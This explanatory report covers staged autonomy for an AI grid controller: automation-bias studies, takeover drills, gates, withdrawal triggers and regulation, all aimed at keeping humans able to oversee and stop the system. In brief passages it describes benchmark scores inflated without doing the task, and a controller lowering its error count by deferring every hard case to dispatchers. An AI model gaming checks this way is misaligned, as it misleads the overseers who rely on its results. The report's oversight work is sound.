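Research on automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Many of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks that matched their real work, the evidence was much weaker or absent. This is encouraging for control rooms, but the survey covers few studies, and people in a short experiment have not spent months receiving good recommendations, as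 operators might.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires, because people approve a stream of requests, stop reading them closely and do less of the underlying work themselves. It is a position paper that draws on other people's research and does not measure how quickly this happens.

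One large experiment measured a decline, though only within a single session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who worked with the company's programming agent, which asked permission before running commands. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring.

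Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The share who rejected it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands regardless of session length.

The testers would also have added little to the automated check. It missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those (5%), so using both would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If human and automated mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16. An operator who plans to have a dispatcher back up an automatic check should measure how many of the check's misses the dispatcher catches, because the dispatcher's overall detection rate may be misleading.

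Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify replacing manual approval as the default. The testers also worked in a test environment with little at stake, the same weakness the 2025 survey found in earlier research. Dispatchers responsible for a real grid would probably do better than 13.6%, but there seems to be no comparable trial from 2025 or 2026 that shows how much better. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

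In its usage data, users approve 97% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most commands are probably harmless, so the two figures do not measure the same thing. Still, people seem to engage more with a few meaningful decisions than with many small ones. The example operator could therefore improve its reviews by asking dispatchers to approve a redispatch plan for the next hour instead of each instruction. If two dispatchers on 12-hour shifts shared 200 individual approvals a day, each would pass the fiftieth about halfway through a shift.

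People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of the same programming agent from late 2025 to early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of the agent's turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

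Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes less favourably that experienced users give agents more freedom but do not intervene much more often. The data can't show whether people step in when necessary, because they count interruptions but not the times people should have interrupted and didn't. In about a third of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

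In a broader sample of Anthropic's customers, the same study found some human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may supervise agents least on the work where mistakes are hardest to spot. These figures come from one company and depend on Claude's own classification of the tasks, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering.

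Grid operators are only beginning to gain comparable experience. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in a transmission control room. It offers dispatchers several plans for relieving overloads over the next 24 hours and leaves them to choose and act. Comparing plans may keep dispatchers more engaged than approving a single recommendation, but that also needs testing.

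### A takeover test for the example controller

Before letting the controller send redispatch instructions without approval, the operator should test whether dispatchers can catch its mistakes and run the grid without it. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Test | What the test team does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Inserts 30 wrong redispatch recommendations over three months | Dispatchers reject at least 27 |
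| Unannounced stop | Switches the controller off without warning | The grid is in a safe state within 15 minutes in every drill |
| Silent failure | Freezes the controller while its screen still shows the last values | Someone notices within ten minutes |
| Manual shift | Keeps the controller off for 12 hours | The usual number of staff keep the grid within its limits |

Planted errors should resemble mistakes that the controller made in shadow mode, since an absurd recommendation would be too easy to catch. The software that enforces the controller's limits must block planted errors even if a dispatcher approves them. The team also has to count how many sound recommendations dispatchers reject, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

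A test with 30 planted errors can reveal a serious problem with supervision but can't prove that supervision is excellent. If dispatchers catch all 30, the operator can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of such errors. If they catch 27, the operator can be 95% confident only that they catch at least 76%. In that case, the operator should set the controller's limits on the assumption that about a quarter of its wrong recommendations will get past a dispatcher.

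Planted errors may also make dispatchers distrust the controller, as Bainbridge warned would happen if a computer's failure rate were artificially raised. If half of the controller's 200 daily instructions are for redispatch and 1% of those are wrong, dispatchers will see about 90 real errors in three months, so planting 30 more would raise the total by a third. The team should tell dispatchers in advance that tests will happen, without saying when, and identify each planted error soon afterwards. Otherwise, dispatchers might blame the controller for the planted errors.

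**Unannounced stops** measure how long the grid takes to reach a safe state, which here means meeting the N−1 rule again. The team should start the clock when the controller stops, not when an alarm sounds, and look at the slowest drill as well as the average. Five drills that took 6, 7, 7, 8 and 22 minutes would average ten minutes, but in the 22-minute drill the line would have disconnected before the grid was safe.

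The main lesson of the 2003 blackout was that an alarm system can fail without operators noticing. In some drills, the team should therefore also disable the controller's own alarm and check that a separate one sounds. Afterwards, the engineers who restart the controller should ask the dispatchers to confirm that it works, which FirstEnergy's computer staff failed to do.

These drills should take place on the real grid only when it has plenty of spare capacity, with an observer who can end them at once. Drills that test severe strain should use a simulator.

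Manual shifts test skill, staffing and equipment together. If the controller issues 30 instructions an hour when the system is under strain, and a dispatcher needs four minutes to make each decision, at least two dispatchers must be free to do the controller's work. An operator that has cut the shift to one person since installing the controller no longer has a human fallback, however skilled that person is.

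A full shift every few months will not maintain skills by itself. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. Mitchell and colleagues add rotation between tasks and training in how to recognise fatigue. This practice reduces the savings from automation, so the operator should include its cost when deciding whether to buy the controller. Bainbridge thought that the most reliable automatic systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise on real faults.

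### When a person makes fast control worse

Some engineers would object to preserving human intervention as a safeguard because it can itself do harm. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer help, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload. On a power grid, requiring human approval can also delay a correct action until it is useless.

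Suppose 99 out of 100 of the example controller's urgent voltage instructions are correct, each has to take effect within 90 seconds, and a dispatcher needs four minutes to check one. Requiring approval would make all 99 correct instructions late just to give the dispatcher a chance of catching the wrong one. A dispatcher who approved an instruction within 90 seconds to avoid the delay would not have checked it properly.

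The objection is sound for decisions this fast, but it doesn't by itself justify removing the person. Bainbridge's rule was that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, however expensive, and that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. To replace the person in the example, the operator would need at least conventional voltage equipment that works without the controller, tested limits on every instruction, and an alarm that does not depend on the controller's software. If the operator cannot provide these, it should run the grid with more slack so that urgent voltage instructions are rarely necessary.

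The 2003 blackout provides evidence both for and against replacing dispatchers with automatic systems. The Task Force found that if northeast Ohio had had automatic load-shedding triggered by low voltage, it might have reduced or eliminated the later overloads that spread the cascade. But automatic relays also made the cascade faster. The relay on the Sammis-Star line treated a heavy load at low voltage as a distant short circuit and disconnected the line, as designed. Other relays then did the same, which left people even less time to respond. An automatic replacement for a dispatcher therefore needs the same joint tests as the controller it protects against.

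People would still have work to do, but mostly before and after the event. NERC's position that operators should have the final input works for redispatch, where a dispatcher has 20 minutes. For a 90-second voltage problem, dispatchers and engineers have to give that input earlier, by deciding which instructions the controller may send and under what conditions it must stop. Afterwards, they can study each automatic action and tighten the limits before the next one.

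## Setting the gates for more autonomy

After the tests and drills, the operator must decide whether the results justify giving the controller more autonomy. A *gate* is the point at which the operator checks stated evidence to make that decision. Eight signals from the earlier tests could help justify opening a gate. The table ranks them by how directly they relate to serious harm.

| Rank | Signal | Reason for its place |
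|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upper bound on the rate of harmful actions | It measures what the operator most wants to know, and includes the uncertainty |
| 2 | Severity-weighted near misses | They give information during long periods without harm, but the link to real accidents is an estimate |
| 3 | Change in the propagation rate, λ | It can reveal a danger that error counts hide, but needs years of records or a good simulator |
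| 4 | Recognition of unfamiliar conditions | Good results on tested conditions say little about others, so the controller has to know when to stop |
| 5 | Joint behaviour under a common shock | It matters more as other automated equipment on the grid grows |
| 6 | Takeover success | People are a backup, and only where they have time to act |
| 7 | Recovery time | It limits the damage after other protections have failed |
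| 8 | Stability after updates | It shows how long the other results stay valid |

The order depends on the setting. An operator approving a thousand identical batteries should put joint behaviour first, because each battery is harmless by itself. For the 90-second voltage instructions in the running example, takeover success hardly matters, because nobody could take over in time.

Stability after updates ranks last of the eight signals, even though a bad update can invalidate the other seven, because the operator can avoid that risk by refusing updates. No similar rule could replace any of the others.

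### Evidence that is weak alone

Vendors tend to cite benchmark averages, months without an incident, high acceptance by staff or a readiness level. An operator should not grant a system more autonomy based on any one of these alone.

A model can raise its benchmark average without doing the task properly. Angelidis and colleagues describe a multiple-choice benchmark for agents that analyse satellite images, on which Llama 4 scored 44.9%, slightly more than GPT-4o. Yet Llama 4 gave its tools the correct settings only 1.3% of the time, and models with no tools reached about 37%. Llama 4 and GPT-4o are now old, but a newer model could benefit from the same flaw.

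Incident-free months are common when harm is rare. If the example controller issued harmful instructions at five times the target rate of one in 100,000, it would still have a 74% chance of completing a month of 6,000 instructions without harm.

Dispatchers accept more of a controller's instructions when the controller improves, but also when they stop reading the instructions. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers became more likely to approve a dangerous command as the session went on. A readiness level has a different weakness, since it may describe an older version of the controller on someone else's grid.

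These measures become more useful in combination. A 99% acceptance rate is reassuring if the same dispatchers also rejected 28 of 30 planted errors.

### A rule for opening a gate

The operator should write down the pass marks before testing starts, because people who have already seen a result tend to find reasons to accept it. Idaho National Laboratory's *COGNITO*, the web version of its readiness tool for grid operators, includes a question about whether the organisation has set thresholds for going ahead and measured its current performance. One purpose is to "prevent endless pilots". Angelidis and colleagues propose a protocol in which the service that will use the agent sets the thresholds.

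The number of attempts also needs a limit. A controller with a 20% chance of passing by luck has a 74% chance of passing at least once if its vendor makes six monthly attempts.

An AI system should gain more autonomy only if it passes on every critical signal, not on an average of them. Telukunta and colleagues classified documented failures of AI agents in production and found that 82% involved more than one of the four areas in their maturity model, which is a reason to doubt that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Their index still lets strong areas raise the overall score. A transmission operator should be stricter, because faster dispatcher drills don't make a controller safer if it cannot recognise unfamiliar conditions.

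Strict gates can reject a sound controller. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of eight independent tests, it has only a 66% chance of passing them all. The operator can reduce this problem by making each test large enough that a sound controller rarely fails by chance, and by allowing one repeat with fresh cases.

Once a gate opens, the operator should widen one dimension at a time, such as the number of power stations, the size of instructions or the conditions in which the controller may act. If something then goes wrong, engineers know which change to examine. Two changes that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. In the running example, the most sensitive line has room for 50 MW. Raising the limit on the running total from 60 to 62 MW could add up to 49.6 MW to that line. Adding a power station that raises the line's share of each shift from 40% to 41% could add 49.2 MW.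 Together, the changes could add 50.8 MW, more than the line has room for.

Any dispatcher on shift should be able to withdraw the controller's permission at once, even though promotion takes months of evidence and several signatures. A mistaken withdrawal usually means that people go back to work they did before, but a mistaken promotion could black out a region. The system still has to hand over control through its tested fallback when permission is withdrawn.

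### Events that return a system to an earlier stage

The operator should agree on these events in advance, so that nobody has to argue for a withdrawal during an emergency.

| Event | Immediate response | Condition for returning |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction causes harm, or gets past the limiting software when it should not have | Shadow mode | Engineers find the cause and repeat every test that should have caught it |
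| The controller acts outside its operating envelope without asking for help | Shadow mode | It passes a fresh set of unfamiliar cases |
| Power flows differ from the prediction by more than the agreed margin | Dispatchers approve each instruction | Engineers correct the simulator and recalculate the limits |
| Near misses exceed the agreed number | Dispatchers approve each instruction | Engineers find the cause, and the next period stays within the limit |
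| The vendor changes the model or a data source | The new version starts in shadow mode | It passes the gates again |
| A neighbour or large customer installs equipment that affects the same lines | Lower limits | The group passes new joint tests |
| Dispatchers fail a drill, or too few are on shift to take over | Fewer and smaller instructions | Staff pass the drill, or more staff return |
| Engineers cannot establish why the controller issued an instruction | Dispatchers approve each instruction | The records are complete again |

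A trigger based on a count of events should be set well above the average count. If a controller averages four near misses every six months, a trigger at five would go off by chance in more than a third of those periods, while a trigger at eight would do so about once in ten years. A single serious event should trigger withdrawal immediately.

### The example controller's route to acting alone

In this illustrative case, the operator is considering more autonomy for redispatch only, which makes up 100 of the controller's 200 daily instructions. Urgent voltage instructions stay in shadow mode throughout.

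Engineers simulate each redispatch proposal. They count it as harmful if it would have damaged equipment or cut off customers even if dispatchers had reacted in their usual eight minutes. They count it as a near miss if it would have overloaded a line but left dispatchers time to correct the overload.

To pass, the model must have an upper bound on its rate of harmful proposals of no more than one in 5,000. Showing a bound of one in 100,000 would take more than eight years for redispatch alone. The operator accepts the much looser limit because it applies to the model's proposals before the limiting software checks them. At that limit, the software would have to block at most one harmful proposal every 50 days on average. A bad measurement could mislead both the model and the software's physical check, but the caps on size, rate and running total would still hold.

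| Months | Stage | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Shadow mode | 18,000 proposals with none harmful, a bound of one in 6,000 | Let dispatchers approve and send its instructions |
| 7–12 | Dispatchers approve each instruction | Seven signals pass, but the controller recognises only 38 of 50 unfamiliar layouts | **Gate failed** |
| 13–14 | The vendor retrains the model | The new version passes replay, simulation and hardware tests | Start shadow mode again |
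| 15–19 | New version in shadow mode | 15,000 proposals with none harmful, a bound of one in 5,000 | Let dispatchers approve its instructions |
| 20–22 | Dispatchers approve each instruction | All eight signals pass | Begin acting alone |
| 23–25 | Acts alone on one pair of power stations, five times a day in quiet hours | 450 instructions, with power flows close to predictions | Extend to 12 stations |
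| 26–28 | Acts alone on 12 stations, still five times a day | Flows still match | Allow one instruction every eight minutes |
| 29–31 | Normal rate, quiet hours only | All signals still pass | Allow strained hours |

The first gate required only the harm and near-miss signals, because dispatchers would still check every instruction. The gate at month 12 required all eight signals, and most of the results looked good. There were four near misses in six months. At one blackout per 1,000 such overloads, that rate implied one blackout every 125 years without the limits, and the pass mark was 100 years. In simulation, λ rose by 0.02, within the permitted 0.05. Starting from 0.4, a rise of 0.05 would add about 9% to total outages. Dispatchers caught 28 of 30 planted errors, and the slowest recovery drill took 13 of the permitted 15 minutes.

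The remaining test used 50 cases, each with two lines out that had never been out together in training. The controller should have stopped or asked for help every time, and it needed to do so in at least 48 cases to pass. It did so in 38 and carried on as normal in the other 12. If the operator had scored each of the eight signals out of 100 and averaged them, the result would have been 97, because the other seven had full marks and this one had 76.

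The vendor suggests a quick fix: make the automatic stop cover all cases with two lines out. Engineers add this rule immediately because it helps and takes little work, but it doesn't count as a pass. The 50 cases were a sample of conditions that the controller had not seen, and a rule for those cases doesn't address the other unseen conditions. The controller therefore stays at the approval stage while the vendor retrains it.

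Engineers repeat the test with a different kind of case, in which a power station and a nearby line are out together, because the vendor has seen the results of the earlier test. The new version recognises 49 of 50 cases. From that result, engineers can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than one in ten, so the automatic stop and the caps remain.

Failing the gate delays independent action by ten months. The operator keeps running the old version under approval until the new one is ready, so dispatchers still get some benefit from the controller.

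In month 34 the neighbouring operator installs the same controller. That event is on the withdrawal list, so both operators lower the running total from 60 to 50 MW until they have repeated the joint tests.

### California's permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a manufacturer needs one permit to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to deploy the cars commercially. California is also the only state that sets a mileage requirement. Most manufacturers must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before testing without one, and another 50,000 without a driver before deployment. For heavy trucks, the requirement is 500,000 miles at each stage.

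Fifty thousand miles of driving provides very little evidence about a car's crash rate. RAND's 2016 report puts the human rate at about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have a 39% chance of driving 50,000 miles without a reported crash. That mileage can expose a car that fails often, but showing that a car is safe requires other evidence.

Much of it comes from a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the case to cover subjects including hazards, test methods, cybersecurity and the response times of remote staff. The DMV may consult outside experts when reviewing the case.

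The state also collects data on near misses. Each month, manufacturers must report when a test driver took over because of a system failure, when a car braked hard, and when a driverless car got stuck in a traffic lane. For a stuck car, they must also state how long it stood there and whether others from the same company were stuck within 50 metres, which would have been useful information in the San Francisco power cut.

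California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to submit a new application to widen its permit. It lists the changes that need one, including new areas, new types of road, different hours and an increase of more than 15 miles an hour in top speed. For most vehicles, the manufacturer must also complete 25,000 test miles and update its safety case. Software updates are not on the list, so a company can replace the program that drives the car without repeating any test miles, provided that it makes none of the listed changes.

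Withdrawal can be much faster than promotion. The DMV normally gives 15 days' notice before suspending a testing permit and 30 days for a deployment permit, but it can suspend either immediately if there is an imminent hazard. It can also reduce the fleet size, operating area or hours, or require a driver in the car. Partial withdrawal suits a grid controller too, because an operator that can only switch the controller off may hesitate to do so over a minor problem.

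Robotaxi companies need separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, and Inside Global Tech notes that the new rules leave those requirements unchanged.

### The EU AI Act's duties for critical infrastructure

The EU AI Act treats some AI safety components in critical infrastructure, including electricity supply, as high-risk. Its duties for these components were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The technical standards and assessment bodies that the duties depend on were not ready.

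It is uncertain whether the example controller would fall under them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system in these sectors counts as high-risk. The amending text on EUR-Lex is meant to limit "safety component" to systems that could harm people's health and safety or property. The original Act also describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it but are not needed for it to function. A vendor could argue that everyday redispatch is part of running a grid and so falls outside that description.

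Where the duties apply, the vendor must manage risks, keep technical records, build in logging and human oversight, and test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set beforehand. The company using the system must monitor it, assign competent people to oversee it, and suspend its use if it appears dangerous. For critical infrastructure, vendors generally assess their own compliance without an outside body.

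Unlike California's rules, the Act has no stages of autonomy. A vendor completes one assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, and the Act does not require a period in shadow mode on the buyer's own grid.

| Signal | California | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on harm | Minimum mileage and crash reports, but no maximum crash rate | Thresholds set in advance, but the vendor chooses them |
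| Near misses | Monthly reports of takeovers, hard braking and stuck cars | Reports of serious incidents, not of near misses in general |
| Change in λ | None | None |
| Unfamiliar conditions | The manufacturer describes how the car responds outside its permitted conditions | Robustness to errors and faults, with no set test |
| Joint behaviour | Reports of several cars stuck together, after the event | Robustness to errors from interaction with other systems, with no test of a group |
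| Takeover success | Training for remote staff and a 30-second limit for answering emergency officials | People must be able to override or stop the system, with no required success rate |
| Recovery time | Two minutes to direct a fleet away from an emergency area, and reports on how long cars were stuck | Backup plans where appropriate, with no time limit |
| Stability after updates | No new miles for a software update alone | New assessment after a substantial modification, except for changes planned in the original one |

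A grid operator could meet requirements like these without knowing whether its controller makes cascades spread further. A regulator would also find it harder to set a limit for λ than for any other signal, because λ differs between grids. But it could still require each operator to measure λ before and after installing the controller and to explain any rise.

### How gates go wrong

People who have to meet a target may find ways to meet it without making the system safer. A vendor can reduce its controller's error count by having it ask for help at every difficult moment, which leaves the hardest cases to dispatchers. The operator should therefore count those requests as well as the errors. Scores can also depend on how lenient the judge is. Angelidis and colleagues found that on one benchmark, a more lenient AI judge raised scores by up to about 15 points without changing the ranking. California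 closes one loophole by making manufacturers report every relevant takeover, even if a simulation predicts that the car would have been fine without it.

A gate can also weaken slowly while people follow the procedure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster, which killed seven astronauts. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had come back damaged from earlier flights, which the design did not allow for. Each time, engineers and managers studied the damage, judged it acceptable and flew again, and each safe return made the next decision easier. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. She concluded that most of those involved were following their organisation's rules, so forms and signatures alone do not prevent it.

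On the example grid, suppose a 20 MW shift should take 8 MW off a line, and the agreed margin of error is 2 MW. After several alarms that reveal no problem, the team raises the margin to 3 MW, and a year later to 4 MW. Each increase looks small, but a shift that has only half its intended effect would now pass. To prevent this, the operator should treat any looser margin as a new gate with its own evidence and signatures, and compare it with the original margin.

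A gate is also weak if the vendor keeps the logs, decides what counts as a near miss and scores the tests, because it then mostly measures the vendor's reporting. If the expert who spoke to Wilden is right, most utilities could not check that reporting. Cheng and colleagues say the records for an AI agent should include at least its changes of state, actions, decisions and requests for help, and every human intervention. The operator should store these itself, along with the model version and the readings the agent received. Before each gate, engineers could pick 20 instructions at random and try to explain them from the records.

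Commercial pressure to pass a controller often comes from the budget. If next year's plan already includes savings from the controller, the operator has to find that money elsewhere when the controller fails a gate. Staff cuts do more lasting damage, because an operator that has let its dispatchers go cannot return to an earlier stage. The operator should keep enough staff to run the previous stage until the controller has worked through at least one season of severe strain.

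The law can also add pressure. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period in the AI Act, under which high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin generally need to comply only after a significant design change. This gives vendors a reason to sell before December 2027, but it does not justify an operator opening a gate early.

### Who should sign

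The person who signs the approval should bear the consequences of a mistake and have the authority to refuse. The vendor should therefore certify its own data but not make the decision. California offers a model of this split. Manufacturers must sign the reports in a deployment application under penalty of perjury, and the DMV then decides whether to approve it.

For the example controller, four people should sign off on promotion: the head of the control room, the engineer responsible for protective relays, a safety assessor who does not report to the project's manager, and the executive accountable for the grid. Each should be able to block it. The night before Challenger's launch, managers at the booster manufacturer overruled their engineers, who had advised against flying in the cold. A majority vote or a final decision by the executive could allow the same mistake.

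The neighbouring operator should see the joint test results and confirm its own assumptions in writing, but a veto over every gate would let it block another company's work for commercial reasons.

Withdrawing autonomy should not require a committee's approval. Telukunta and colleagues describe the management theorist Stafford Beer's idea of an alarm channel that carries severe warnings past the normal hierarchy to someone with authority to act. A dispatcher or relay engineer should have such a channel, and the operator should not penalise anyone for a withdrawal that turns out to be unnecessary.

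### What waiting costs

People can object that caution also does harm. A controller that makes fewer mistakes than human dispatchers prevents no outages while it runs in shadow mode. Kalra and Groves made the equivalent argument for cars in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report. In most of the futures they modelled, allowing driverless cars when they were only 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

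Waymo's record gives the argument some support. A regulator that had demanded near-perfect evidence before allowing driverless cars would have given up much of the 68% reduction in crashes that the IIHS study found.

Operators should therefore set gates by comparing the AI system with the people who do the work now, measured in the same way. While the example controller is in shadow mode, engineers should also simulate the consequences of the dispatchers' own instructions. If one in 20,000 of the dispatchers' instructions is harmful, an operator that requires a rate of one in 100,000 from the controller before letting it act at all could be keeping the less safe option for years.

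On a coupled grid, however, average error rates are not enough to decide whether to grant more autonomy. In the earlier λ example, the controller raised λ from 0.4 to 0.8, which increased cascades of more than ten outages from one in 40 years to one every two years. If λ had stayed at 0.4, halving the initial outages would have cut these cascades to one in 80 years. The operator would have to be more than 97% sure that λ would stay at 0.4 to expect fewer large cascades after switching. It would be worth waiting for better evidence about λ, even if that meant losing a good deal of benefit in the meantime.

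Tight limits would lower the confidence the operator needs. If they kept the bad outcome to one large cascade in 20 years, with the same benefit in the good outcome, the operator would need to be only about 67% sure. In practice, the required confidence would be somewhat higher, because a tightly limited controller could relieve fewer overloads and would therefore bring less benefit. The harm from delay is still a good reason to let the controller make small, reversible changes early, but it is a weak reason to give it wide powers before there is enough evidence.
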